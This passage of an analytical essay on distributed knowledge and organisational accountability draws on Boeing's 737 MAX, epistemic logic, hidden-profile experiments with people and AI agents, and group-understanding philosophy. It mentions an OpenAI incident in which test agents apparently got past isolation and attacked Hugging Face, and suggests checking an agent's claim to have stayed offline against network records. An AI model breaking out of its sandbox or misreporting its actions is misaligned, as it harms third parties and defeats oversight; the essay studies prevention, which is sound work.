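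OpenAI accepts that it responded poorly to early warnings and failed to escalate them properly. It names no individual as responsible and is still reviewing how its staff handled the warnings. It has promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

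The 30-minute rule changes what people have to understand. In June, the test continued because the staff on call didn't see enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to establish that it was safe to continue. If they were unsure, the test would stop, even if nobody had worked out what the agents were doing.

Public authorities may find it harder to hold OpenAI to account. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover that model.

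### The AI supply chain

Boeing and OpenAI each employed most of the people who had the missing information. The people who each understand part of an AI product often work for different companies and never meet.

David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Under guidelines for responsible AI, engineers are supposed to consider how their systems might cause harm. Many of those interviewed didn't think they could do this, or that it was their job. They built modules for others to combine, and tended to see questions about harm as work for somebody earlier or later in the chain. The interviews are more than four years old, and 27 people are too few to show how common the attitude is. But the interviews suggest that an engineer can regard not knowing how their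 work will be used as a normal part of the job.

European law divides the work in a similar way. *Regulating AI Agents* describes three main roles under the EU's AI Act. The company that provides a general-purpose model usually knows most about the model. The company that builds a system on it knows more about the system's purpose, and the organisation that deploys the system is well placed to know how people use it.

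A model provider can't fully anticipate what an agent will do with particular tools in a particular workplace. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a small experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

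The Act largely relies on companies further down the chain to work out how the combined system behaves from what their suppliers tell them. A recent amendment strengthens their position somewhat. A company that adapts a general-purpose agent to rank emergency patients, which is a high-risk use under the Act, takes on a provider's duties. The original provider must then supply technical documents, describe known ways in which the system fails, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. For the outside suppliers of an agent's tools, the Act relies mainly on contracts.

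When something goes wrong, the same division makes it hard to find out why. Providers must report a serious incident if they can establish a causal link to their system. With an agent, the harm may come from the model, a tool and a local setting acting together, and the evidence may belong to several companies. The provider of a high-risk system has to investigate, but the Act doesn't specifically require it to report what it finds. A voluntary code sets higher expectations for the companies that make the most capable models. An investigator might be able to explain everything after a week of interviews, but that helps the victims much less if nobody has to give the interviews or publish the explanation.

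People can't sue under the Act itself, although they may be able to under other European laws, so enforcement rests almost entirely with the EU's AI Office and national authorities. *Regulating AI Agents* proposes pooling information in the AI Office, or another central body, so that somebody can see risks that span several companies. This seems a sensible start, but the AI Office had only 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units with many other duties. The FAA's experience with Boeing shows that documents can reach a regulator without anyone having the time or expertise to connect them. Pooling also can't supply facts that no company has collected.

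All this is partly a prediction. The Act's duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so it isn't yet clear how well companies will share what they know.

### What nobody passed on, and what nobody knew

In both the Boeing and OpenAI cases, some of the trouble arose because information didn't reach the people who needed it. The test pilot knew that he had needed more than ten seconds, and the team at OpenAI knew what they had seen in May. The FAA and the leaders handling the July incident could have used that information without becoming experts in flight software or AI agents, but somebody had to tell them and they had to take it seriously.

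The combined hazard on the 737 MAX was different, because it seems nobody had a warning about it to pass on. Between them, Boeing's staff knew that MCAS now worked at low speed, that it depended on the sensor, that sensors can fail, and that a pilot might respond slowly. The danger arguably followed from those facts. If so, it was part of Boeing's pooled knowledge, which is everything that follows from the combined knowledge of a group's members, whether or not anyone has drawn the conclusion. Forwarding more messages might have helped, but somebody would still have had to do the analysis.

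Requiring one person to understand the whole system looks most attractive in this case, because an engineer who understood MCAS, the sensor and the cockpit might have seen the danger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review instead recommended analysing every change at the level of the whole aircraft, including its crew, and encouraging manufacturers to have a safety group independent of the designers, with the authority to influence the design. That would give a team the job of combining the facts.

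Some facts were unknown to everyone, so pooling knowledge would not have revealed them. OpenAI's isolated computers depended on software with undiscovered flaws. Nobody could have deduced exactly how the vending machine would behave at a newspaper from its record at Anthropic. Even a person who knew everything known at the time could have learned these things only through further testing or experience.

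It is easier to see which pieces of information belong together after something has gone wrong. Investigators of the 737 MAX knew which sensor and which software to look at. The people certifying it had a huge number of documents and could not use a crash to work out which ones belonged together. OpenAI likewise says that some early signals should have led to a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". In late May, the team that saw the message board didn't know that Hugging Face would be the company to warn.

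## Why do separate pieces of knowledge so often fail to combine?

Boeing's staff may have had between them every fact they needed to recognise the danger of MCAS, but nobody put the facts together. We can use logic to describe exactly what a group in that position knows and what changes when its members share their information, but not to explain why they so often fail to share it. The best evidence on why they fail comes from forty years of psychology experiments, which researchers have recently repeated with AI models.

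### What a group knows before anyone speaks

In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, a person knows something if it is true in every situation they can't rule out. Someone in a windowless room can't rule out that it is raining, so they don't know that it is dry. Halpern and Moses applied this approach to groups in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, which first appeared in 1984. The paper was about networks of computers, but its definitions work equally well for people.

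Write $K_i\varphi$ for "person $i$ knows that $\varphi$ is true". A group $G$ can then know $\varphi$ in four senses, from the weakest to the strongest:

- $D_G\varphi$, distributed knowledge: $\varphi$ is true in every situation that no member can rule out.
- $S_G\varphi$, someone knows: $K_i\varphi$ holds for at least one member.
- $E_G\varphi$, everyone knows: $K_i\varphi$ holds for every member.
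- $C_G\varphi$, common knowledge: everyone knows $\varphi$, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Logicians call a group's pooled knowledge "distributed knowledge." It rules out every situation that at least one member can rule out, so a group can have distributed knowledge of something that none of its members knows.

The invented hospital is an example. Let $L$ stand for "a missing laboratory value gives seriously ill patients low scores", $M$ for "the night feed omits that value", and $W$ for "patients with low scores wait at night". Let $H$ be the dangerous conclusion, that the score is making seriously ill patients wait overnight. Suppose that $H$ is true exactly when $L$, $M$ and $W$ are all true, and that everyone involved would agree about that. There are eight possible situations:

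| Situation | $L$ | $M$ | $W$ | $H$ | Who can rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | true | nobody |
| 2 | true | true | false | false | ward manager |
| 3 | true | false | true | false | IT staff |
| 4 | true | false | false | false | IT staff, ward manager |
| 5 | false | true | true | false | developer |
| 6 | false | true | false | false | developer, ward manager |
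| 7 | false | false | true | false | developer, IT staff |
| 8 | false | false | false | false | all three |

The developer knows $L$, so the developer can rule out situations 5 to 8. Patients are in danger in only one of the four remaining situations, so the developer doesn't know that they are in danger. The IT staff and the ward manager don't know it either, since each of them also has four situations left. But situation 1 is the only one that nobody can rule out, and $H$ is true in it. So $D_GH$ holds although $S_GH$ does not.

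If the developer and the IT staff compare notes, situations 1 and 2 remain, and only the ward manager can rule out situation 2.

The gap between what each person knows and what the group knows grows quickly with the number of facts. If twenty people each knew a different one of twenty yes-or-no facts, each person alone would still have 524,288 possible situations to choose between, but by pooling their facts they could identify the actual one.

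### Having the information and sharing it

A group can have enough information to infer something before its members have shared that information. Ågotnes and Wáng (2016) draw this distinction in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, although people sometimes describe distributed knowledge as what a group would know if its members could communicate without limit. They call the sharing "resolving" the group's distributed knowledge, and write $R_G\varphi$ to mean that $\varphi$ is true after the members have told each other everything they know. In the hospital example, resolving replaces each person's list of open situations with the group's list, which contains only situation 1. All three people then know $H$, so $R_GE_GH$ is true, although $E_GH$ was false before they spoke.

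A group can have distributed knowledge of something that its members can't learn by sharing information. For example, consider the sentence "seriously ill patients are waiting, and the ward manager doesn't know it". Before anyone speaks, this is distributed knowledge, because the three facts imply the first half and the ward manager can tell that she doesn't know it. Once everyone has shared their information, she does know it, so the sentence is false and nobody can know it.

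Plain facts such as $H$ don't have this problem. *Learning What Others Know* (2021) shows that a group can make such a fact common knowledge by sharing information among its members exactly when the group has distributed knowledge of it. So the hospital only needs its members to share the facts they already have.

It doesn't need common knowledge either, because the ward manager can protect her patients as soon as she knows $H$ herself. Halpern and Moses show that practical systems can't strictly attain common knowledge. Suppose the developer emails a warning to the ward manager. He doesn't know that she has read it until she replies, she doesn't know that he has read her reply until he answers, and no number of further emails gives them common knowledge. If a group had to have common knowledge of a danger before anyone could be responsible for it, nobody in an organisation that relies on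 messages could ever be responsible for one.

All these definitions assume that people draw every conclusion that follows from what they know. They also leave out how people decide what to mention. In a real group, someone has to mention a fact before others can combine it with what they know, and often no one does.

### Why shared facts crowd out the rest

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate came with 16 pieces of information. Candidate A had eight strengths and four weaknesses, while B and C each had four strengths and four weaknesses. The remaining pieces were neutral.

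In some groups, every student read all the information. In others, the researchers divided it so that A looked worse than B to each student. Each student read only two of A's eight strengths but all four of its weaknesses, and all four of B's strengths but only one of its weaknesses. Different students read different strengths of A and different weaknesses of B, so the group as a whole had all the information. Psychologists now call this arrangement a hidden profile. The students knew that other members might have information they lacked.

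Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83 per cent chose A. Of the 38 groups with divided information, only seven (18 per cent) did, and each of those seven included at least two members who had favoured A from the start. Under the division just described, discussion made matters slightly worse, raising the share of students who preferred B from 61 per cent to 75 per cent.

Some of the 38 groups received a different division of the information, designed to split their members between B and C. Stasser and Titus expected the disagreement to draw out more information and so help A, but it didn't.

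They attribute the results to two biases in what people bring up. A fact is more likely to come up if four people know it than if only one does, because any of the four can mention it. People also tend to remember and mention whatever supports the option they already prefer.

The first bias can do a lot of damage without the second. Suppose each student has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact they know. This figure is made up, but it shows the effect. A fact that one student knows comes up 30 per cent of the time, and a fact that all four know comes up with probability

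$$1-(1-0.3)^4\approx 0.76.$$

In an average discussion, people would then mention 2.4 of A's strengths and 3.0 of its weaknesses, but 3.0 of B's strengths and 1.2 of its weaknesses. B would look better even if nobody argued for a favourite.

Repetition may add to the problem. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* notes that groups also repeat shared arguments more often, and attributes part of the failure to people not correcting for this, even though repetition alone is no reason to give an argument more weight.

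In the original experiment, A was "best" only by a count of strengths and weaknesses, so a student who cared more about one policy than about several others could reasonably have chosen differently. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that largely removes this doubt, because the researchers gave group members shared preferences and paid them for good choices. The groups still picked the inferior option most of the time.

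Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in 2012. They found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided than when everyone had all of it, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

More discussion may not solve this problem. Another meta-analysis, by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch, covered 72 studies and 4,795 groups, according to The Psychologist. Groups that shared more unique information tended to decide better, but groups that talked more tended to share less of it. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) likewise found that decision quality depended only on how much unique information the group discussed, although not every experiment has found that link.

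The hospital's position is harder than the students' in one way, because the students were at least in the same room to discuss the same question.

### The same task with AI agents

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of AI agents. In one, four agents must choose among three places to go in an emergency. They all know that a bridge leads to West City. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The two facts rule out the bridge together, but neither does alone.

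Across 15 models, groups with information divided among their members chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. The best group, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Human groups also tried three of the tasks. They made the right choice 12.5 per cent of the time before discussion and 38.5 per cent afterwards. People who had all the facts from the start got 60.4 per cent right, so discussion recovered only about half of the accuracy lost by dividing the facts.

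Li and colleagues then tested why the process fails. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 3.7 per cent when they discussed freely and 92.6 per cent when the researchers made every agent disclose all its information in the first round. The agents could evidently draw the conclusion once they had the facts. Asking them to share everything helped much less, raising the score on three tasks to 46.7 per cent, against 73.3 per cent for a single agent with full information.

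A short procedure worked better than the instruction. Each agent had to offer one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, the agents summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1's score on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 80 per cent, and two Gemini models improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Sharing every fact is easy when there are only eleven, as in the emergency task, but a developer knows thousands of facts about a piece of software and can't recite them all at a meeting. They have to choose which ones to mention, and to choose well they need some idea of how other people will use them.

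### How software companies lose what they know

Gogoll argues that morally important knowledge disappears in three ways before it reaches the people who make decisions in software companies. The first is dispersal, an idea he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could collect all the knowledge an economy uses, because much of it is local, changing and hard to put into words. Markets work without a planner because prices summarize this knowledge. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without knowing why.

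Prices let people act on a conclusion that nobody had to understand as a whole. But Gogoll sees nothing comparable for moral knowledge inside a company. If a developer knows that a storage layer keeps users' data for 72 hours after they ask for its deletion, no price or budget changes to alert anyone else. Asking developers to report anything with ethical implications doesn't solve this, since they would need to know how people use the system to tell which details have such implications.

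The second way is that someone knows a fact but doesn't see what it means. Engineers have a rich vocabulary for speed, cost and reliability, and in those terms keeping data for 72 hours is a sensible compromise between storage and performance. That description seems complete, so the developer has no reason to look for another, such as that keeping the data breaks a promise to users.

The third is a loss of credibility. Suppose the developer sees the problem and raises it. Colleagues trust developers about code, but not necessarily about ethics. A manager may treat the concern as purely technical, or pass it to the legal department without the technical details that made it worrying. Others may tell the developer to stick to engineering. After a few such experiences, developers may stop speaking up. This loss is separate from the bias in the student experiment, where nobody had a rank or a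 department.

Gogoll illustrates this with an insurance company whose software converts customers' addresses into data about their neighbourhoods. The data engineer knows that the neighbourhood data closely track race and income, but sees them as just a feature that improves predictions. The actuaries know that the resulting scores set prices for health and life insurance. The lawyers know that many jurisdictions forbid pricing by race and that using substitutes for race is legally unclear. Marketing knows that the company advertises its fairness, and management knows that the company wants to avoid such substitutes.

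### Would one remedy be enough?

Because three separate mechanisms block the knowledge, Gogoll concludes that no single remedy, whether ethics training, a review board or a reporting channel, can close the gap. He supports this with a small formal model. For a decision $d$, $R(d)$ is the set of ethically relevant relations, each of which links a fact about how the software works to a fact about how people use it. $V(d)$ contains the relations for which at least one employee has the necessary facts. $U(d)$ contains those that an employee also recognises and communicates with enough credibility to have an effect. The ethical knowledge gap is the share that never gets that far:

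$$G(d)=1-\frac{|U(d)|}{|R(d)|}.$$

In his example, a decision involves ten such relations. Someone has the facts for six of them, employees recognise three, and only one influences the decision, so the gap is 90 per cent. The numbers are illustrative.

They do allow a test of his claim. Six in ten relations pass the first stage, half of those pass the second, and a third of those pass the third. Suppose a remedy repairs one stage completely and leaves the pass rates at the others as they were:

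| What the company repairs | Someone has the facts | Recognised | Has an effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 3 | 1 | 90% |
| Dispersal | 10 | 5 | 1.7 | 83% |
| Recognition | 6 | 6 | 2 | 80% |
| Credibility | 6 | 3 | 3 | 70% |
| Recognition and credibility | 6 | 6 | 6 | 40% |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Gogoll is right that no single repair closes the gap, and the table also supports his view that repairs work better together. Repairing recognition alone adds one relation and repairing credibility alone adds two, but repairing both adds five. But he goes too far when he writes that closing one mechanism while leaving the others intact "produces no net improvement". By his own numbers, each repair helps on its own, and the best one triples the number of relations that have an effect. His statement would be true only if some other stage let nothing through, for instance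 if managers ignored engineers completely.

The experiments also count against the stronger claim. Forced disclosure nearly solved the problem for the AI agents, although it did not directly address recognition or credibility. Presumably those agents recognised the importance of a fact once they saw it, and believed one another. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that human teams made better decisions with an appointed devil's advocate than in free discussion, but had more personal conflict. It also warns that the benefit may shrink when the profile is more deeply hidden. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, are closer to Gogoll's view. In their model, a group needs the right amount and balance of both discussion and information processing.

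The formal model also counts a relation as visible only if a single employee has all the facts needed for it, a weakness that bears on whether one person must understand. At the hospital, nobody has all three facts, so the danger falls outside $V(d)$ and can't enter $U(d)$ unless somebody's knowledge changes. The insurance example has the same problem, since it requires knowledge from five departments, while the model's relations link only two facts. The model tracks what happens to a conclusion that one person could already have drawn. It has no step in which two people talk and discover something new, which Ågotnes and Wáng's operation describes. Gogoll's practical proposals include this step. He wants companies to bring developers and people who know the users together at points of likely risk, and to make comments from outside a person's own field a required part of the discussion.

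Appointing one person to combine the facts does not guarantee that they will be combined. In Scrum, a common way of organising software teams, a product owner represents the users' needs to the developers. Gogoll calls this a single point of failure, because the product owner learns about the 72 hours only if a developer thinks them worth mentioning. He also suggests, as a hypothesis for research, that a senior developer might know both how the storage works and how vulnerable the users are, and still not connect the two, treating the matter as a question of performance.

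A rule requiring the hospital's IT staff to report every value a feed omits avoids some of these difficulties, because the staff don't have to see why an omission matters or persuade anyone that it does. But somebody had to suspect that omissions could matter before writing the rule, and the rule won't catch a kind of danger that nobody has thought of.

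## Can a team understand what none of its members understands?

Some teams routinely combine their members' knowledge every few minutes. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) describes one such team aboard the USS Palau, a US Navy helicopter transport, as it entered San Diego harbour. Philosophers who think that a group can know or understand something in its own right often begin with this example.

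### A position every three minutes

Close to land, the Palau's navigation team had up to ten members, who usually worked out the ship's position every three minutes. Charles Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describes the steps:

1. One member announces over the intercom that it is time to take bearings.
2. Two operators, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks that the team has already chosen. A scale linked to the gyrocompass, which finds true north, gives the direction of each landmark.
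3. They read the numbers over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. A plotter uses a tool like a protractor to draw a line on the chart for each landmark. The three lines form a triangle, and the ship is inside it.
5. Another member measures the depth of the water. The navigator and an assistant supervise, interpret the results and give orders to the helmsman.

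Two lines are enough to give a position, but they nearly always cross somewhere, so the plotter could easily miss a misread number. With three lines, a serious mistake usually produces a large triangle.

The operators on the Palau can do their jobs without knowing where the ship is, and nobody is aware of everything going on at any moment. But according to Bazerman, the navigator has an overview of the whole process from long training and experience, so this isn't really a team in which no single person understands the process. The navigator understands how to fix a position, but he can't stand on both sides of the ship, keep the log and draw the lines, all within three minutes. *Group Understanding* (Boyd, 2021) quotes Hutchins's conclusion that nobody acting alone could have kept control of the ship and brought it safely to anchor, which is a claim about what people could do rather than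 what they understood.

The crew faced a harder problem when the gyrocompass failed. The operators could still measure a landmark's angle from the ship's bow, but the plotter needed its direction from true north. To convert one into the other, somebody had to add the heading shown by the magnetic compass, a correction for the ship's own magnetism (deviation), and a correction for the difference between magnetic and true north (variation):

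$$\text{true bearing}=\text{angle from bow}+\text{compass heading}+\text{deviation}+\text{variation}.$$

If a landmark is 40° to the right of the bow, the compass reads 300°, and the corrections are 2° and 14°, then the true bearing is 40° + 300° + 2° + 14° = 356°. Converting three bearings in this way takes nine additions. But the last three terms are the same for every landmark, so a team that adds them together first needs only five.

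At first, the recorder and the plotter divided the arithmetic differently from one bearing to the next. After some confusion, they settled into a stable and efficient arrangement. Hutchins argues that they were using it before either had worked it out as a plan. This is the best evidence from the Palau that a team can arrive at something no member had in mind. The example is modest, though, because they found only a better way to share sums that each of them could do.

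### Landing speeds on a card

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins makes a bolder claim about a smaller team. An airliner's wings are built for fast flight and don't produce enough lift if the aircraft slows down too much. To land, the crew has to enlarge the wings by extending panels called slats and flaps. If the crew extends them too late, the aircraft may stall, and if it extends them too early, the air puts a heavy load on them. The right speeds for extending them depend on the aircraft's weight, so they differ from one landing to the next.

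Pilots of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 look up these speeds instead of calculating them. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while they are not yet busy, one of them reads the plane's weight from a display and finds the matching card in a booklet. The card for 122,000 pounds gives a minimum of 227 knots with nothing extended, 177 with the slats out, and 128 for landing with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilots put the card where both can see it and slide small markers to these speeds around the edges of their airspeed dials. The pilot who is flying can then watch the needle approach the next marker. Before landing, each pilot checks their own markers against the card and the other pilot's markers, and confirms aloud that they agree.

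In more than 100 flights as an observer, Hutchins never saw a crew fail to set these speeds. He argues that the cockpit as a whole, including the pilots, the card and the dials, remembers them. But remembering a speed is different from understanding it. The pilots can use the figure of 177 knots without being able to derive it. The card has no entry for a damaged wing, so to choose a speed in that case, the pilots would need to know something about why the numbers are what they are.

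The ship and the cockpit share several features that help explain their success. Mistakes show up quickly, as a large triangle or as two markers that don't match. Everyone who needs the result can see it in one place, on the chart or the card. People also know something about each other's work. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation* quotes Hutchins's view that the navigation team is robust when one component fails because of how knowledge is distributed among its members. According to *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, navigation staff move through increasingly difficult jobs, so seniors can supervise and advise people whose work they have done.

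### Who does the grasping?

Boyd gives three minimum requirements for understanding why something is so. A person must have some representation of it and the reasons for it, the representation must be accurate, and the person must grasp how the reasons support the conclusion. Philosophers disagree about what grasping is, but Alison Hills treats it as a set of abilities. Someone who grasps an explanation can put it in their own words, draw conclusions from it, and do the same in a similar case. Someone who has only memorised it may not be able to do any of this. By this standard, the ward manager who received a one-line warning knows that low scores are unreliable at night but doesn't understand why.

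Grasping a set of facts means seeing how they bear on one another. Three people can clearly hold three facts between them, but it is much less clear how a group could grasp those facts if none of its members does. Boyd calls this the problem of distributed grasping.

We could avoid the problem by adopting a summative account, on which a group understands something only if all or most of its members do. Boyd thinks this gives the wrong result for two historians, Celine and Tamika, who disagree about why Rome fell. Celine blames barbarian invasions and Tamika blames corruption. In his story, either cause would have been enough, so each historian partly understands what happened. But as a pair they would argue and give no consistent explanation, so each has some understanding that the pair lacks.

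Counting votes on each cause doesn't help much in deciding whether a group accepts an explanation. Suppose an event has two causes, and one member accepts only the first, another accepts only the second, and a third accepts both. Each cause has a majority of two to one, but only one member accepts the full explanation. Whether the group accepts it depends on whether we count votes on each cause or on the full explanation.

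Boyd instead proposes that a group can grasp something when its members rely on one another in the right way. He models this on physical grasping, as when four friends pull a man from a river with a rope that none of them could hold alone. Each knows that they share a goal and need the others to achieve it. Likewise, a group grasps a conclusion and its reasons if these are represented somewhere in the group, and if the members recognise that they are contributing to a shared goal that none of them could reach alone. Boyd calls this second condition mutual p-reliance, where "p" stands for whatever the group is trying to understand. The reliance must be mutual, so a class doesn't understand its group project if one student did all the work.

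Boyd illustrates the idea with two garages. At Dependable Autobody, specialists in engines, brakes and wheels check each car in turn and trust one another's work. At Dysfunctional Autobody, equally skilled mechanics work in a haphazard order and keep double-checking one another's work because they don't trust it. Both garages fix cars. But suppose a noise comes from bad brakes combined with bad alignment. He thinks only the first garage could understand the noise, because its mechanics would talk to each other and find the cause.

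In this example, talking seems to matter more than trust. If the brake specialist and the wheel specialist each found a small fault, judged it harmless, and passed the car on with complete confidence in the other, they could miss how the two faults combine. Checking other people's work is what distinguishes the bad garage, yet airlines require their pilots to do it, and a crew can rely heavily on each other while still cross-checking everything.

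The difficulty grows with the size of the group. Boyd allows that people in a large laboratory may rely only on their own team, as long as the teams rely on one another. OpenAI's staff probably met that condition in July 2026. The people running the hacking tests relied on others to isolate the computers, and the leaders handling the incident relied on colleagues to tell them what mattered. They still didn't know about the message board that other colleagues had seen. Boyd can reply that a group must also represent the reasons, beyond its members relying on one another. But he deliberately leaves open what it takes for a group to represent something, and that question seems to raise much of the problem of distributed grasping again.

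### Abilities, commitments and pianos

Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, argues that because we can't look into other people's minds, when we say that someone understands geometry, we are judging what they can do. One correct answer isn't enough, since they might have memorised it. They also have to be able to explain it another way, apply it, recover from mistakes and say what would happen if things were different.

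Groups clearly have abilities, and Delarivière asks when an ability belongs to the group and when it belongs to its members. He compares two imaginary groups taking an exam. In the Composite Class, randomly chosen people each add their own answers to the same paper. On the Expert Planet, every inhabitant plays the role of one neuron in an expert's brain, and the planet as a whole fills in the exam. Treating the class as a single thinker doesn't help, because its answers aren't coherent. The planet behaves exactly like an expert, and we can't predict its answers by asking the inhabitants what they believe. For Delarivière, talk of a group's understanding is more than shorthand when it helps explain what the group does and that explanation can't be straightforwardly translated into one about the members.

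The Palau is closer to the class than it might seem. Its results do fit together, but five numbered steps were enough to explain how its crew worked out the ship's position and who did what. The team's response to the broken gyrocompass is harder to break down this way, though a patient observer could still describe who added which numbers. Delarivière doesn't say whether any real group qualifies.

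His test also raises a problem for anyone who hopes that group understanding will help people control a machine. A group passes most convincingly when we can't easily trace its abilities to particular members, so we may not know whom to ask when it makes a mistake.

Malfatti (2022), in *Understanding phenomena*, gives an example much closer to ordinary life. She thinks that to understand a phenomenon, a person needs a theory, map or model that gives accurate information about it. The person must be able to use that theory, map or model and reasonably endorse it, which means taking it to be good enough for finding out what the world is like.

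Malfatti first considers a panel of experts who disagree about COVID-19 and settle on everyone's second choice, which turns out to be right. But the panel might have been lucky, so she turns to a group of science teachers who privately deny that humans are changing the climate. Their headteacher asks them to answer students' questions, and they agree that as a group they should follow the scientific community. They study the reports and learn to explain the theory well. In her view, no teacher understands climate change, because none of them personally endorses the theory. But the group endorses it because of the evidence, so she concludes that the group understands something that no member does.

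Even if she is right, this is almost the reverse of the hospital's problem. Every teacher can explain the whole theory but isn't committed to it, whereas everyone at the hospital is sincere but nobody has the whole explanation. Malfatti admits in a note that each teacher understands the theory. She replies that she could change the example so that the group can do things its members can't, or that it is enough for one of the requirements to be met only by the group. The first reply raises Boyd's problem again. The second may defend the idea of collective understanding, but it doesn't show that people with separate facts can grasp how those facts fit together.

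Ludwig (2015), in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, thinks that arguments of this general kind often go wrong at an earlier step. Suppose that several people lift a piano. None of them could have lifted it alone, but we don't conclude that an extra agent, the group, must have done the lifting. There was one event, and each of them helped to bring it about. Let $x$ range over the members, let $A(x,e)$ mean that $x$ is an agent of event $e$, and let $L(e)$ mean that $e$ is the raising of a piano. "We lifted a piano" can then mean either of two things:

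$$\forall x\,\exists e\,\bigl(A(x,e)\wedge L(e)\bigr)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\exists e\,\forall x\,\bigl(A(x,e)\wedge L(e)\bigr).$$

In the left formula, each person lifted a piano, possibly a different one, while in the right formula they all contributed to the same lift. Neither formula includes a group as an agent in addition to its members.

Ludwig says the same about thinking. In one of his cases, several people assemble a radio, each remembering different steps and knowing whom to ask about the rest. The members' memories, skills and prompts to one another explain how the radio gets built, so a group mind would add nothing to the explanation, even though it is natural to say that the group remembers how to build it. He also imagines three people who each devote a lifetime to the same problem, one after another, until the last of them solves it. They solved it together, but they could not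 have formed a single mind because all three were never alive at the same time.

He accepts that a group could in principle have a mind, and denies only that examples like these show that any actual group has one. He does not object to saying "the group understands" if it just means that the members can solve the problem by dividing the work, but he finds that claim trivial.

Ludwig's argument seems right about the Palau, since we can explain everything the crew did without supposing that the team had a mind. It also answers one of Boyd's arguments, that if nobody at the garage understands how to fix the entire car, the understanding must belong to the group. Several people may each understand part of the repair, with no person or group understanding all of it. But someone deciding whether to sail on the ship would be much safer with a team whose members can jointly explain what is happening,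 spot mistakes and adapt when a compass breaks than with one whose members merely know different facts. These abilities account for most of the value of integrated understanding, whoever or whatever we credit with them.

### A proof and a climate model

The Palau's crew could all meet on one ship. Two scientific projects show what happens when dozens or hundreds of people contribute over decades.

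The first is the classification of the finite simple groups. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that combine according to certain rules. Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of all finite groups, a little like prime numbers in arithmetic. The classification theorem lists them all in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, which runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles. In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2021), Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell argue that any adequate account of how mathematicians know this theorem must include their social organisation.

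Probably no one has ever checked the entire proof. But mathematical results have an advantage over facts about a hospital's software, because each article states exactly what it proves and assumes. Another mathematician can then build on the result without following every step. If all the parts are correct and they cover every case, the theorem follows. People can therefore use the theorem even though few of them could explain why it is true.

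Checking the proof took much longer than checking a ship's position. Leading mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one part had a serious gap. A few specialists knew about it, while many others treated the theorem as settled. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. Mathematicians have since been writing a more unified proof, partly because ageing experts hold much of the knowledge needed to follow the original.

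The parts of a climate model are hard to separate. Different teams write the code for the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land, often building on code from people who left long ago. They then adjust the parts to work together, so an error in one part can hide an error in another. In *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014), Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla argue that research of this kind can leave nobody able to vouch for the whole. Contributors make many small choices, such as which errors matter most, and these choices can reflect different interests and values. Someone who inherits the code may not know a choice was made. The authors think accountability requires a model of the collaboration itself, including how its members' interests and methods might affect the results.

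Climate models are still useful because scientists can compare them with the observed climate and with other teams' models. A bad result can show that something is wrong, as a large triangle does on a chart, but finding the faulty part may take years.

### Could an AI developer work like the ship?

In most respects, an AI developer is more like the climate modellers than the navigators. Its model, tools, tests and safeguards affect one another, so people can't check each part separately and add up the results. But the developer could copy some of what works on the Palau.

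Feedback is probably the easiest place to start. The ship's crew got a new position every three minutes, whereas OpenAI took about eight weeks after first seeing the message board to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its new 30-minute rule for severe alerts should help, but an alarm usually detects only what it was designed to detect. Three bearings can reveal a mistake even if nobody predicted its cause. A developer could similarly compare independent records of the same test, such as the agent's own report, the network traffic and the changes to files. If the agent reports that it stayed offline but the network records show that it didn't, staff have a reason to stop before they know what went wrong.

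A developer could also borrow the pilots' habit of checking each other's settings aloud. Before restarting a test, the people running it and the security team could compare what they believe about internet access, communication between agents and earlier alarms. At OpenAI in July, this might have alerted the people who needed to know about the message board.

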